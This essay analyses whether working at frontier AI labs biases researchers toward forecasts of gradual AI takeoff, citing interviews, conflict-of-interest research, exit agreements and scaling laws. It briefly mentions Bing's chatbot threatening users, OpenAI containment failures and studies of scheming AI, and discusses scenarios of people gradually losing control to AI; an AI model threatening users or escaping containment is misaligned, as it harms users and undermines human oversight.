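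The researchers' method of classifying opinions adds some uncertainty. Field developed the interview themes alone, so nobody could check how often a second reader would have agreed with him. He and his co-authors used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the participants' positions for the charts, giving it one anonymised transcript at a time. But the divide also appears in what participants said about their own workplaces. All the lab employees reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work, whereas one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it.

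This difference doesn't support the charge of bias, which requires lab staff to be more gradualist than comparable outsiders. The available evidence suggests they are less gradualist than academics and AI authors, and probably more gradualist than MIRI, a small institute with an unusually strong commitment to the opposite view.

### The optimists of 2019

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five researchers about why they were relatively hopeful about advanced AI. All five seemed to reject the idea of a takeoff with a large jump. Several also expected developers to fix problems as they appeared, which is much easier to believe if the problems appear one at a time. Critics later called these opinions convenient for the labs.

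Only one of the five, Paul Christiano, then worked at a lab. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, introduced him as a member of OpenAI's safety team. Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave were PhD students at CHAI, according to the interview with Shah and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. Ernest Davis was a professor of computer science at New York University. Robin Hanson was an economist who had been arguing against Yudkowsky since 2008. He thought that innovation, including in AI, tends to be gradual rather than lumpy, according to the summary of his interview in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

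These five people aren't a representative sample, because AI Impacts chose them for their optimism. Gradualism is one of the most common reasons for optimism, so it isn't surprising that they shared it. Similar interviews with pessimists would have included more believers in sudden takeoff. Still, the interviews show that by 2019 some well-informed people were reaching the gradual view from economics, computer science and graduate study, without a lab's salary or access to its unpublished results.

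Much of their reasoning wasn't technical either. Christiano told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, that people should start out doubting that any given problem will reduce the value of the future by as much as 10%. He also disagreed with MIRI about evolution, which produced humans who don't pursue its "goal" of spreading their genes. MIRI takes this as a bad sign for attempts to control what an AI wants. Christiano answered that people could probably breed animals slightly smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile, if they tried. Making or rejecting that argument doesn't require having seen a training run at OpenAI.

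### Christiano before and after OpenAI

Christiano's opinions are the best documented, and he published them before OpenAI existed. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano (2014) listed what he thought would be the most important effects of human-level AI. Economic growth would accelerate, human wages would fall, and goals other than human ones would begin to shape the future. He added, "None of these changes are likely to occur in discrete jumps." He published this in August 2014, while he was a graduate student. OpenAI was founded sixteen months later, and he joined it in 2017.

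He did not expect the changes to be slow. He thought growth would become at least ten times faster, and that some four-year periods would bring more change than the previous 200 years. One of his reasons was a simplified story about automated research. Suppose that a year of human effort halves the cost of running an AI system. If AI then does the research, and each halving of its cost lets twice as much of it work on the next one, the following halving takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The intervals add up to one year:

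1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

After a year, the rate of progress would in theory be infinite. Christiano said reality was very unlikely to be so simple, since each improvement gets harder to find and cheap research isn't always quick. But he expected these limits to matter only when AI was far beyond human level. So by 2014 he already believed that progress could be both continuous and explosive, the combination he later defended as "slow takeoff".

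Christiano also credited Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI's long-term effects, with many of his points, and noted that two of the three impacts he described featured prominently in Hanson's speculation about an economy of simulated human minds. Christiano's gradualism drew on ideas from an economics department and a circle of researchers at non-profits, and none of it required a job at a company.

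His picture of how things might go wrong hardly changed either. In 2014, he imagined a company like PepsiCo run so independently by machines that it pursued a mission no human cared about. When he spoke to Filan after leaving OpenAI, he compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but can never find out why nothing happens. In both cases, people lose control little by little as machines come to do more work than anyone can supervise. He told Filan that his default expectation was that the world would "gradually drift off the rails".

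After Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, he could have revised his view without risking his job, but he didn't. He left largely to do more theoretical work, as he told readers in *AMA* that spring, and not because of a dispute about takeoff. His belief in continuity came before his employment and outlasted it, so the job is a poor explanation for it.

The job may still have affected how sure he was. He gave no probability for a sudden takeoff in 2014, so we can't tell whether the one-in-three chance he gave years later was higher or lower than before. He might have joined OpenAI thinking the odds were even, then grown more confident that takeoff would be gradual. His case is also compatible with selection. Gradualists have more reason to work on current systems, and a lab has more use for people who think such work will help, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI's best-known safety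 researcher had already been a gradualist for years.

### Shah before and after DeepMind

Shah favored slow takeoff before DeepMind offered him a job. On 6 August 2019, as a PhD student, he told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that he thought slow takeoff much more likely than fast. He gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even if the people most worried about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. His most important reason was that gradual development would let people correct AI systems while using them. CHAI (2020) announced in July 2020 that he had accepted a job at DeepMind, and by January 2021 CHAI reported that he was working on the company's technical AGI safety team.

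In the interview Shah was already more trusting of AI developers than many critics would like. He thought they would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He also expected them to fix the underlying causes of failures instead of patching the surface and releasing the system again. He gave the example of the large amount of research that followed when people noticed that AI systems were unfair. He thought companies had been right to keep using those systems in the meantime, because the benefits outweighed the harm. Shah, who was then at a university, was making an argument close to the one OpenAI later made for iterative deployment.

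Students who hope to work at a lab may have reasons to think well of labs before one hires them, but this effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement with a future employer. Students at CHAI also had other options. Of the three whose new jobs CHAI announced together, Shah went to DeepMind, while Jaime Fernández Fisac and Dylan Hadfield-Menell became professors at Princeton and MIT. The three would make a good small comparison because they trained in the same group at about the same time, but this would require knowing what each expected of takeoff in 2019 and what each expects now.

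In 2019, Shah had counted on people having time to notice problems and correct them. His published position after almost five years at DeepMind is, if anything, less reassuring. The company's 2025 safety paper, which he co-wrote, assumes continuity but warns that if AI systems come to do the research, there is a significant chance of "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time". He and his co-authors were planning for a period in which people might not have time to notice and correct problems.

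The comparison isn't exact, because in 2019 Shah was answering questions about his own beliefs, whereas the 2025 paper is a company plan with many authors. A careful plan allows for unlikely events, so Shah may still consider a sudden acceleration improbable. But if DeepMind had been pushing him towards a comfortable forecast, it would be odd for him to write about such an acceleration in the company's main public statement on safety.

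### Ngo, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner

Richard Ngo, another prominent writer on takeoff, is harder to use as a test because he moved between labs. He had already worked on safety at DeepMind when he published his fullest early account of the risks, *AGI safety from first principles*, in September 2020. In it he favoured a continuous takeoff, arguing that many researchers would be competing to build general abilities into their systems, that computing power grows fairly steadily and that technologies seldom advance in jumps. He joined OpenAI in 2021, so the essay shows that he was a gradualist before he went there, but not whether he was one before he joined DeepMind. People outside the labs had been giving the same reasons for years, so he probably didn't need to work at DeepMind to arrive at them.

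Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI and then became known for forecasting a rapid takeoff. Kokotajlo had written about takeoff before he joined in 2022. In a 2019 essay that AI Impacts republished, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he argued from historical analogies that one group could gain a commanding lead over the rest of the world even if takeoff lasted years. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused an exit agreement that would have restricted his criticism of the company. A year later he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence in less than a year.

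Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman systems until the company dismissed him in April 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness*, published that June, argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that huge numbers of copies of it might then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. His best-known earlier work was about economic growth and existential risk, so there is no comparable forecast from before he joined.

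If working at a lab reliably made people gradualists, these two would be surprising cases. A defender of the charge could reply that they spoke freely because they had left, and that the job shaped the views of those who stayed. But this reply makes the charge hard to refute, because gradualists who stay then count as evidence for it, while people with alarming forecasts who leave count as exceptions. One test would be whether people's forecasts changed when they left. Kokotajlo's worries about takeoff began before he joined OpenAI, and Christiano's gradualism continued after he left, so neither shows such a change.

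Researchers who leave a lab can still have a stake in their forecasts. When Aschenbrenner published his essays, he had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and people who believed him would have had a reason to invest. Kokotajlo had no such business, but his reputation as a public critic depended partly on the danger being near. If Christiano's salary is a reason to discount his forecast, these interests are a reason to discount Aschenbrenner's and Kokotajlo's somewhat too.

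The two men's forecasts are also closer to the labs' own than the word "rapid" suggests. Both men start from existing trends and expect the automation of AI research to speed them up. Neither relies on an unexpected discovery that turns a weak system into a superintelligence overnight. Their takeoffs would probably count as fast by Christiano's economic definition, but on continuity their forecasts are much closer to DeepMind's safety plan than to Yudkowsky's early writings. Former and current employees seem to disagree mainly about how long takeoff will last, the question in which the companies have the weakest business interest.

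### Lab employees in 2026

More than 1,100 lab employees had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it launched in July 2026. That number makes it hard to attribute concern about the speed of AI development to a few eccentric former employees. It is also large relative to the research staff at the frontier companies, which numbers in the thousands. But not every employee is a researcher, and because signing was voluntary, the list omits colleagues who disagreed or who agreed but feared the consequences.

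A signature is even weaker evidence of someone's views on takeoff. One employee may want a slower pace because automated research could get out of hand within months, while another may be a committed gradualist who thinks gradual progress is safe only if it is slow enough for people to react. Both could sign the same letter. A signature also doesn't show what someone believed before a lab hired them.

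A paper published that September shows more about what its authors believe. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued that AI-driven research might compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors included Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the economist Anton Korinek, who listed both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations. Most of the others worked at universities or non-profits, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model Alexander had discussed in 2023.

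Chan and colleagues examine the feedback loop that DeepMind's researchers had modelled, in which AI improves AI. They write that once AI reaches expert level at a cost like today's, a single developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Progress then speeds up only if the returns to research effort, *r*, exceed 1, the same threshold as for *λ*/*β* in DeepMind's model. They cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

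Other obstacles might well slow or prevent an explosion. If researchers' experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause one. Long training runs take months however clever the researchers are, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The authors call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They claim that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, so Pachocki and Clark have not put their names to a forecast that it will happen.

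Someone who believes AI progress has been gradual so far could accept all of this. The authors call recent progress "rapid but largely steady" and say that an intelligence explosion would be a change from it. Christiano had described a similar loop in 2014. But one signatory leads research at OpenAI, and an employee whose job had taught him to expect a comfortably long takeoff would find the paper awkward to sign.

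The paper can't show that insiders have changed their minds, because it doesn't record what its lab authors expected before they took their jobs. Three people who chose to take part also can't represent thousands of colleagues. The paper does show that some senior lab scientists and some of the best-known outsiders could agree on the same text about the danger of a very fast takeoff. An employer's influence explains at most a small part of that agreement, since Hinton, Bengio and Davidson accepted the same evidence without working for a frontier lab.

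## How a lab job can change what a researcher believes or says

No published study seems to have measured whether working at a frontier lab changes people's views on takeoff. The surveys that compare industry with academia cover different people at one point in time, and most are about something other than takeoff. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent in both industry and academia put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 experts, about ten of whom worked on safety. The safety group mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while answers from industry varied more, but when someone wants AGI to arrive doesn't show what kind of takeoff they expect.

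In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) suggested a better design, which would compare researchers' work before and after they join a company. They found at least one company author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers about language processing, and on more than a third of the papers from 2024, so such a study would have many researchers to follow. They did not run the study themselves, and it would measure what researchers publish, which may differ from what they believe.

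The evidence about takeoff is therefore indirect, drawn from research on conflicts of interest in other fields and from people who have described working at the labs. A job can change what researchers privately believe or what they say in public, or it can leave both alone and change only who stays at the company. Researchers who censor themselves in public can still tell a friend their real opinion, but a private conversation doesn't correct for the job's influence on that opinion.

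### Pay and private judgement

Pay is the most obvious influence. A researcher with shares in a lab gets richer as it grows, and may lose a lot of money by concluding that the next training run is too dangerous. In traditional economic models, someone in this position can still see the truth but has a reason not to tell it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* by paying people for accurate private judgements after they had taken a side.

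In one experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an adviser. All four read the same information. The advisers first gave their clients a valuation, which both sides saw, then wrote a private one that only the experimenters would see. They earned a bonus if the private figure came within $3 million of an estimate by a panel of professors. The professors' estimate was $14 million. Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. This gap, more than half of the professors' estimate, appeared after a single session of advising a stranger.

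Moore and his co-authors also varied how the advisers were paid. Some earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the advisers' private valuations. But with only 56 advisers across six conditions, the study could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

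Moore and his colleagues suggested that people who take a side for money may not need to change their minds to explain their own behaviour, because the pay explains it. If this is true at the labs, a researcher who joined for the salary might judge takeoff more fairly than one who joined to save the world.

### Loyalty to colleagues

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts. He wrote of his own analysis, "I'm sure there has been some bias".

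Moore and his co-authors tested loyalty in another experiment, in which every adviser received the same fixed fee. Some advisers spent a few minutes getting to know their clients, others sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and others never met them. The private valuations again leaned towards the client, to a similar degree in all three groups. Advisers who never met their clients showed less bias than the rest ($1.4 million against $3.5 million), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

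The bias therefore did not depend on friendship, and acting for one side may have been enough to produce it. This evidence suggests that safety researchers are most at risk when they speak for the company, for instance by defending its safety plan against critics, and less at risk when they only run experiments. But the volunteers knew their clients for about an hour at most, while colleagues at a lab can work together for years.

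Professional experience offers limited protection. Moore and his colleagues gave five hard accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the largest American firms. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, and more experienced auditors did no better. The effect is smaller than in the other experiments, though the client was imaginary and the auditors had nothing to gain.

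People also misjudge how biased they are. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use "moral seduction" to describe how professionals can be compromised without noticing. Brundage could be right that he was biased and still have little idea by how much. A lab researcher who sincerely says the job has had no effect could also be wrong.

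Safety researchers and their colleagues can also influence each other. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that members of an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so safety researchers who keep giving persuasive warnings will make the whole lab more worried. If so, safety researchers may have absorbed some of the engineers' optimism and passed on some of their own fear. This could help explain why lab employees in Field's interviews took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did.

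### Useful work and research on current models

People like to think that their work matters. When they notice that their behaviour doesn't fit their beliefs, they often change the beliefs, because they can't change what they have already done. A researcher who has spent four years testing chatbots would find it painful to conclude that the tests are irrelevant to the systems that matter. If progress is gradual, those years were worthwhile. This could change what the researcher privately believes, even if the work were unpaid. Someone at a non-profit who has spent ten years preparing for a sudden leap has the same reason to keep expecting one.

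A lab's choice of research topics can affect the published evidence even if nobody changes their mind. Safety teams at labs mostly study their employers' models. This research produces results and is easier to justify to a company than theorizing about systems that don't exist yet. After several years, the published evidence will consist largely of findings about gradual changes between existing models, because few people at the labs have worked on anything else.

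Social media research is the closest comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's rules would normally require them to disclose. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed any tie.

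Authors with company ties were especially common on papers about misinformation, which often describe experiments on why people share false headlines, but scarce on papers about the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This fits Bak-Coleman and his co-authors' earlier worry that companies would direct attention towards users' choices and away from the design of their products. But they couldn't show that company funding caused the pattern. Researchers who already cared about users' behaviour may have been more likely to seek that funding.

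*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company can choose scientists whose views already suit it, pay them, and otherwise leave them alone. Those scientists then publish more, win better jobs and become more influential, without ever writing something they don't believe. In the social media papers, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. An AI lab that hired gradualists would likewise make gradualism more prominent, even if it never asked anyone about takeoff.

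According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the tobacco industry's research council refused to fund proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive, and the industry paid for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with technology companies' funding of AI ethics, but they say they can't prove that those companies intend to influence academics. Court cases exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but nobody has comparable records from the AI labs.

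Studies of the AI field itself give less cause for alarm, but they are shallow. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 conference papers and found that company papers mentioned social impact about as often as academic ones. Their word search couldn't separate serious warnings from perfunctory sentences in introductions. Only three papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, although 15–20% of the purely academic ones acknowledged a company. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite unfunded work less, which could make shared assumptions harder to notice.

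### What companies let researchers publish

Medicine has by far the most evidence on how a company's money affects published findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

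Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Estimates for harmful side effects were too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

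On most standard measures, the sponsored studies were no worse in method than the others, and they reported better blinding (keeping participants from knowing who gets which treatment). Sponsors therefore seem to influence results in ways that the usual checks miss, perhaps by choosing favourable comparisons or publishing selectively. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often, so some of the bias probably came from how the researchers described their results. Forecasts of takeoff leave more room for this kind of bias than drug trials do, because no one can test takeoff experimentally.

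Even careful researchers have to make choices that can favour their employer. When Meta's staff studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they treated results as significant if *p*, the probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance, was below 0.1. A later collaboration with academics on the 2020 election found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with *p* = 0.015. After correcting for having tested many outcomes, the team got *p* = 0.076 and treated the effect as not significant. The correction is good practice, but as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their co-authors point out, the corrected result would still have met the 0.1 threshold that Meta used when testing for benefits.

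A company can also withhold findings that its own staff believe. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their colleagues cite ExxonMobil, whose scientists made very accurate predictions of global warming from the late 1970s. Their jobs hadn't spoiled their forecasts, but the company chose not to disclose them. Similarly, an AI lab could employ many people who privately expect a fast takeoff while publishing mostly reassuring work.

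AI companies review what their researchers publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that the review affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may block. A former researcher also said that OpenAI set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Transformer let the former employee speak anonymously, so readers can't check what he worked on or why he left.

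Brundage, who publicly made a similar complaint, had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. He still thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits, but said OpenAI's had "become too much" for him. Business Insider reported that he also described a feeling among staff that "speaking up has big costs". OpenAI disbanded the team he had been advising, which worked on preparing for AGI, but Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that the company offered to support his later research. A few months later, he publicly disputed the company's account of GPT-2.

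The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025. He told colleagues that the economic research team felt a growing tension between careful analysis and advocacy for the company, according to WIRED, a source for eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Other people told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's research covers disruption as well as benefits.

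These accounts show that OpenAI influenced what its researchers said in public, but none of them is about takeoff. A reviewer who worries about the company's image might well approve a forecast of very fast progress, since it makes the product look powerful. That reviewer would probably object to a forecast that people will lose control, whether suddenly or over ten years. Company review would then make the published work more optimistic without making it more gradualist.

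When a researcher worked at a lab also matters. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the commercial side. Transformer says that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules from about 2022, as they turned to selling products. Christiano had left OpenAI by then, so he wrote his main essays on takeoff when the company interfered much less.

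Silence can also deprive outsiders of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Without one, Habryka and Christiano had to guess how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. OpenAI was more open about its own containment failures in 2026, though it still limited what Apollo could publish.

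### Exit agreements and Kokotajlo's equity

Until 2024, OpenAI also tried to control what people said after they left. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and that even mentioning the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Futurism quotes her estimate that these were "likely worth millions of dollars" to a typical employee.

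Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, though he expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. This shows that he clearly believed what he was saying about OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because sincere people can be wrong and he was objecting to how the company behaved.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that the provision should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. The company then promised not to cancel former employees' equity and released most of them from the agreement.

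The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because employees couldn't know that it wouldn't. It affected public statements rather than private beliefs, and only some statements about takeoff. A former employee could safely predict that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in a month, but could not safely add that OpenAI was unprepared for it. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore not a sign that they were satisfied with the company.

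### Who stays

Departures can change the balance of opinion at a lab even if no one changes their mind. Suppose a team has 50 people who expect a gradual takeoff and 50 who expect a fast one. If 10% of the gradualists and 30% of the fast-takeoff believers leave each year, and the lab hires no replacements, about 40 gradualists and 25 fast-takeoff believers remain after two years. The gradualist share rises from 50% to 62%.

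OpenAI lost many people who worked on safety. When Brundage left, Fortune (2024) described him as another long-serving safety researcher to go. But he, Kokotajlo and Christiano left for different reasons. Brundage wanted to publish freely and be independent, Kokotajlo had lost confidence in the company, and Christiano, the best-known gradualist, wanted to do more theoretical work. These departures probably left OpenAI with a staff that trusted the company more. Whether they also raised the share of gradualists depends on how strongly trust in the company correlates with gradualism, which nobody has measured.

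Dismissals affect who remains in the same way, and may also frighten those who stay. Timnit Gebru says that Google fired her in 2020 after she refused to retract a paper about the problems of large language models. She worked on the ethics of existing systems, not on takeoff, but all her colleagues could see what had happened.

### Davidson's talk and criticism from current staff

In September 2023 Davidson, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a talk on fast takeoff at Anthropic, which would be surprising if the labs discouraged their staff from thinking about it. He told the staff that once AI could do all their research, software might improve ten times faster. Training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times (10^0.4) as efficient each year, so ten years of such progress in a single year would make them 10,000 times as efficient (10^(0.4 × 10)). He compared this to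 going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4, but starting with a system already as good at research as the people in the room.

He then gave reasons this might not happen. One was that ideas get harder to find, the problem behind the ratio *λ*/*β* in DeepMind's model. Suppose one AI researcher needs three months to write three papers, which together double the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, two AI researchers finish them in two months, so progress accelerates. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows. Studies of image recognition suggested that each doubling takes slightly less than twice as much work as the one before, so progress would barely accelerate, though Davidson called the data extremely noisy.

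Davidson had also addressed two obstacles that Chan and colleagues later listed: long training runs and the computing power that experiments need. He argued that a lab whose software had become 10,000 times as efficient could train for one month instead of three and keep a 3,333-fold gain. He thought the need for experiments was the strongest objection, but that AI researchers could avoid errors in planning them and stop unpromising ones early. He concluded that none of the obstacles was decisive and that nobody should be confident either way.

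The talk shows that Anthropic's employees could hear a detailed case for fast takeoff at work from someone not on the company's payroll. It doesn't show how many of them agreed, and the published transcript carries a disclaimer that its content doesn't necessarily reflect the views of Anthropic or its staff. Davidson's advice was also fairly easy for a lab to accept. He wanted labs to watch for signs that AI was speeding up their research and to have outside oversight and better security in place by the time those signs appeared, but he didn't tell them to stop in the meantime.

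Current employees have also publicly asked for a slower industry, most visibly in *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, Brundage urged his colleagues to keep raising concerns inside OpenAI when he resigned, which suggests he thought they could. However, criticising the whole industry is safer than criticising one's own employer, and safer still when a thousand colleagues or the chief scientist have done it too. A junior researcher who thinks the company's next model is too dangerous to train has much less protection if they say so.

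### Pressure at non-profits and funders

Employers and friends can also influence researchers outside the labs. Most independent safety organisations depend on a small group of donors, many of them connected with effective altruism. Transformer reports that the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, used to employ Davidson. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses in the same article.

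A non-profit that concluded advanced AI was safe would struggle to explain why donors should keep funding it. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who warned that studies of scheming AI systems come mostly from a small, overlapping group of authors, who are sincerely worried and may therefore read too much into a model's behaviour. Shared donors and friends may also draw researchers towards the same few topics.

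This pressure favours belief in danger more than belief in a fast takeoff. Open Philanthropy, for example, employed Davidson while he developed a model in which AI advances quickly but without jumps. MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation with a stake in the fast-takeoff view. Its founder has defended that view since 2008, and a researcher there who became a gradualist would have to disagree with him and question much of the institute's earlier work.

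Organisations outside the labs can also have reasons to think well of them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, responded to the essay against lab jobs by saying that such jobs can be the best step for some readers, even outside safety. If lab work turned out to be harmful, 80,000 Hours would have given many people bad advice. METR, which tests the labs' models, was started by a former lab employee and has hired others. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have friends or partners at a frontier lab. So not all independent researchers have an interest in disagreeing with the labs, and some would find it socially awkward to do so.

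In the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, the buyers' advisers were about as biased as the sellers'. The two sides' private valuations averaged $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, close to the professors' $14 million. Averaging the forecasts of lab staff and MIRI researchers would work as well only if the two groups were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. The experimenters ensured something like this by assigning people to sides at random, but researchers choose where to work, often because of what they already believe.

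## What researchers could see from inside the labs

Defenders of the lab researchers can argue that working at a lab changed the researchers' beliefs without biasing them. Perhaps they became gradualists because they had seen results that outsiders hadn't. That would refute the fourth premise of the charge, but only if insiders had the relevant evidence well before anyone else and that evidence favoured a gradual takeoff.

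Lab staff see more than outsiders do. They use new models months before the public does, follow training runs as they happen and hear about failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into training that did not directly shape any public product, so outsiders saw little of what the company learned from it. Lab staff also know how much their colleagues rely on the models, and some of them know what the company expects from models it hasn't trained yet.

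### Scaling laws

For years, the best evidence for smooth progress was the scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's errors to the computing power used to train it. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In its simplest form the law is

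*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^*f*.

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *C*₀ and *f* are constants that researchers estimate from already trained models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that nearly all studies that fit this form find *f* to be about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model that starts with a loss of 2 would improve as follows.

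| Computing power, relative to the start | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.78 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.59 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 37% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power (2^20). At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, reaching that much would take between eight and nine years. The returns diminish steeply, but predictably enough for a developer to plan around them.

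For GPT-4, OpenAI used a slightly more realistic formula, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing power a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

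An employee who watched that prediction come true had good reason to expect the next model to fit the curve too. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published the result in March 2023, so its staff had this evidence to themselves for only about seven months. The general pattern was public much earlier. Researchers at Baidu described it in 2017, and OpenAI published its main paper on scaling laws in January 2020.

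OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or computing power, and its graphs show computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders could learn that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss, but without these details they couldn't use the same curve to predict the loss of its next model.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Anthropic researchers argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) that developers can predict a model's overall loss but not its particular abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter version. Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter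 model scored 60%.

Loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict. Ganguli and his co-authors compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. They took their examples of sudden abilities from published papers, so outsiders could have reached the same conclusion.

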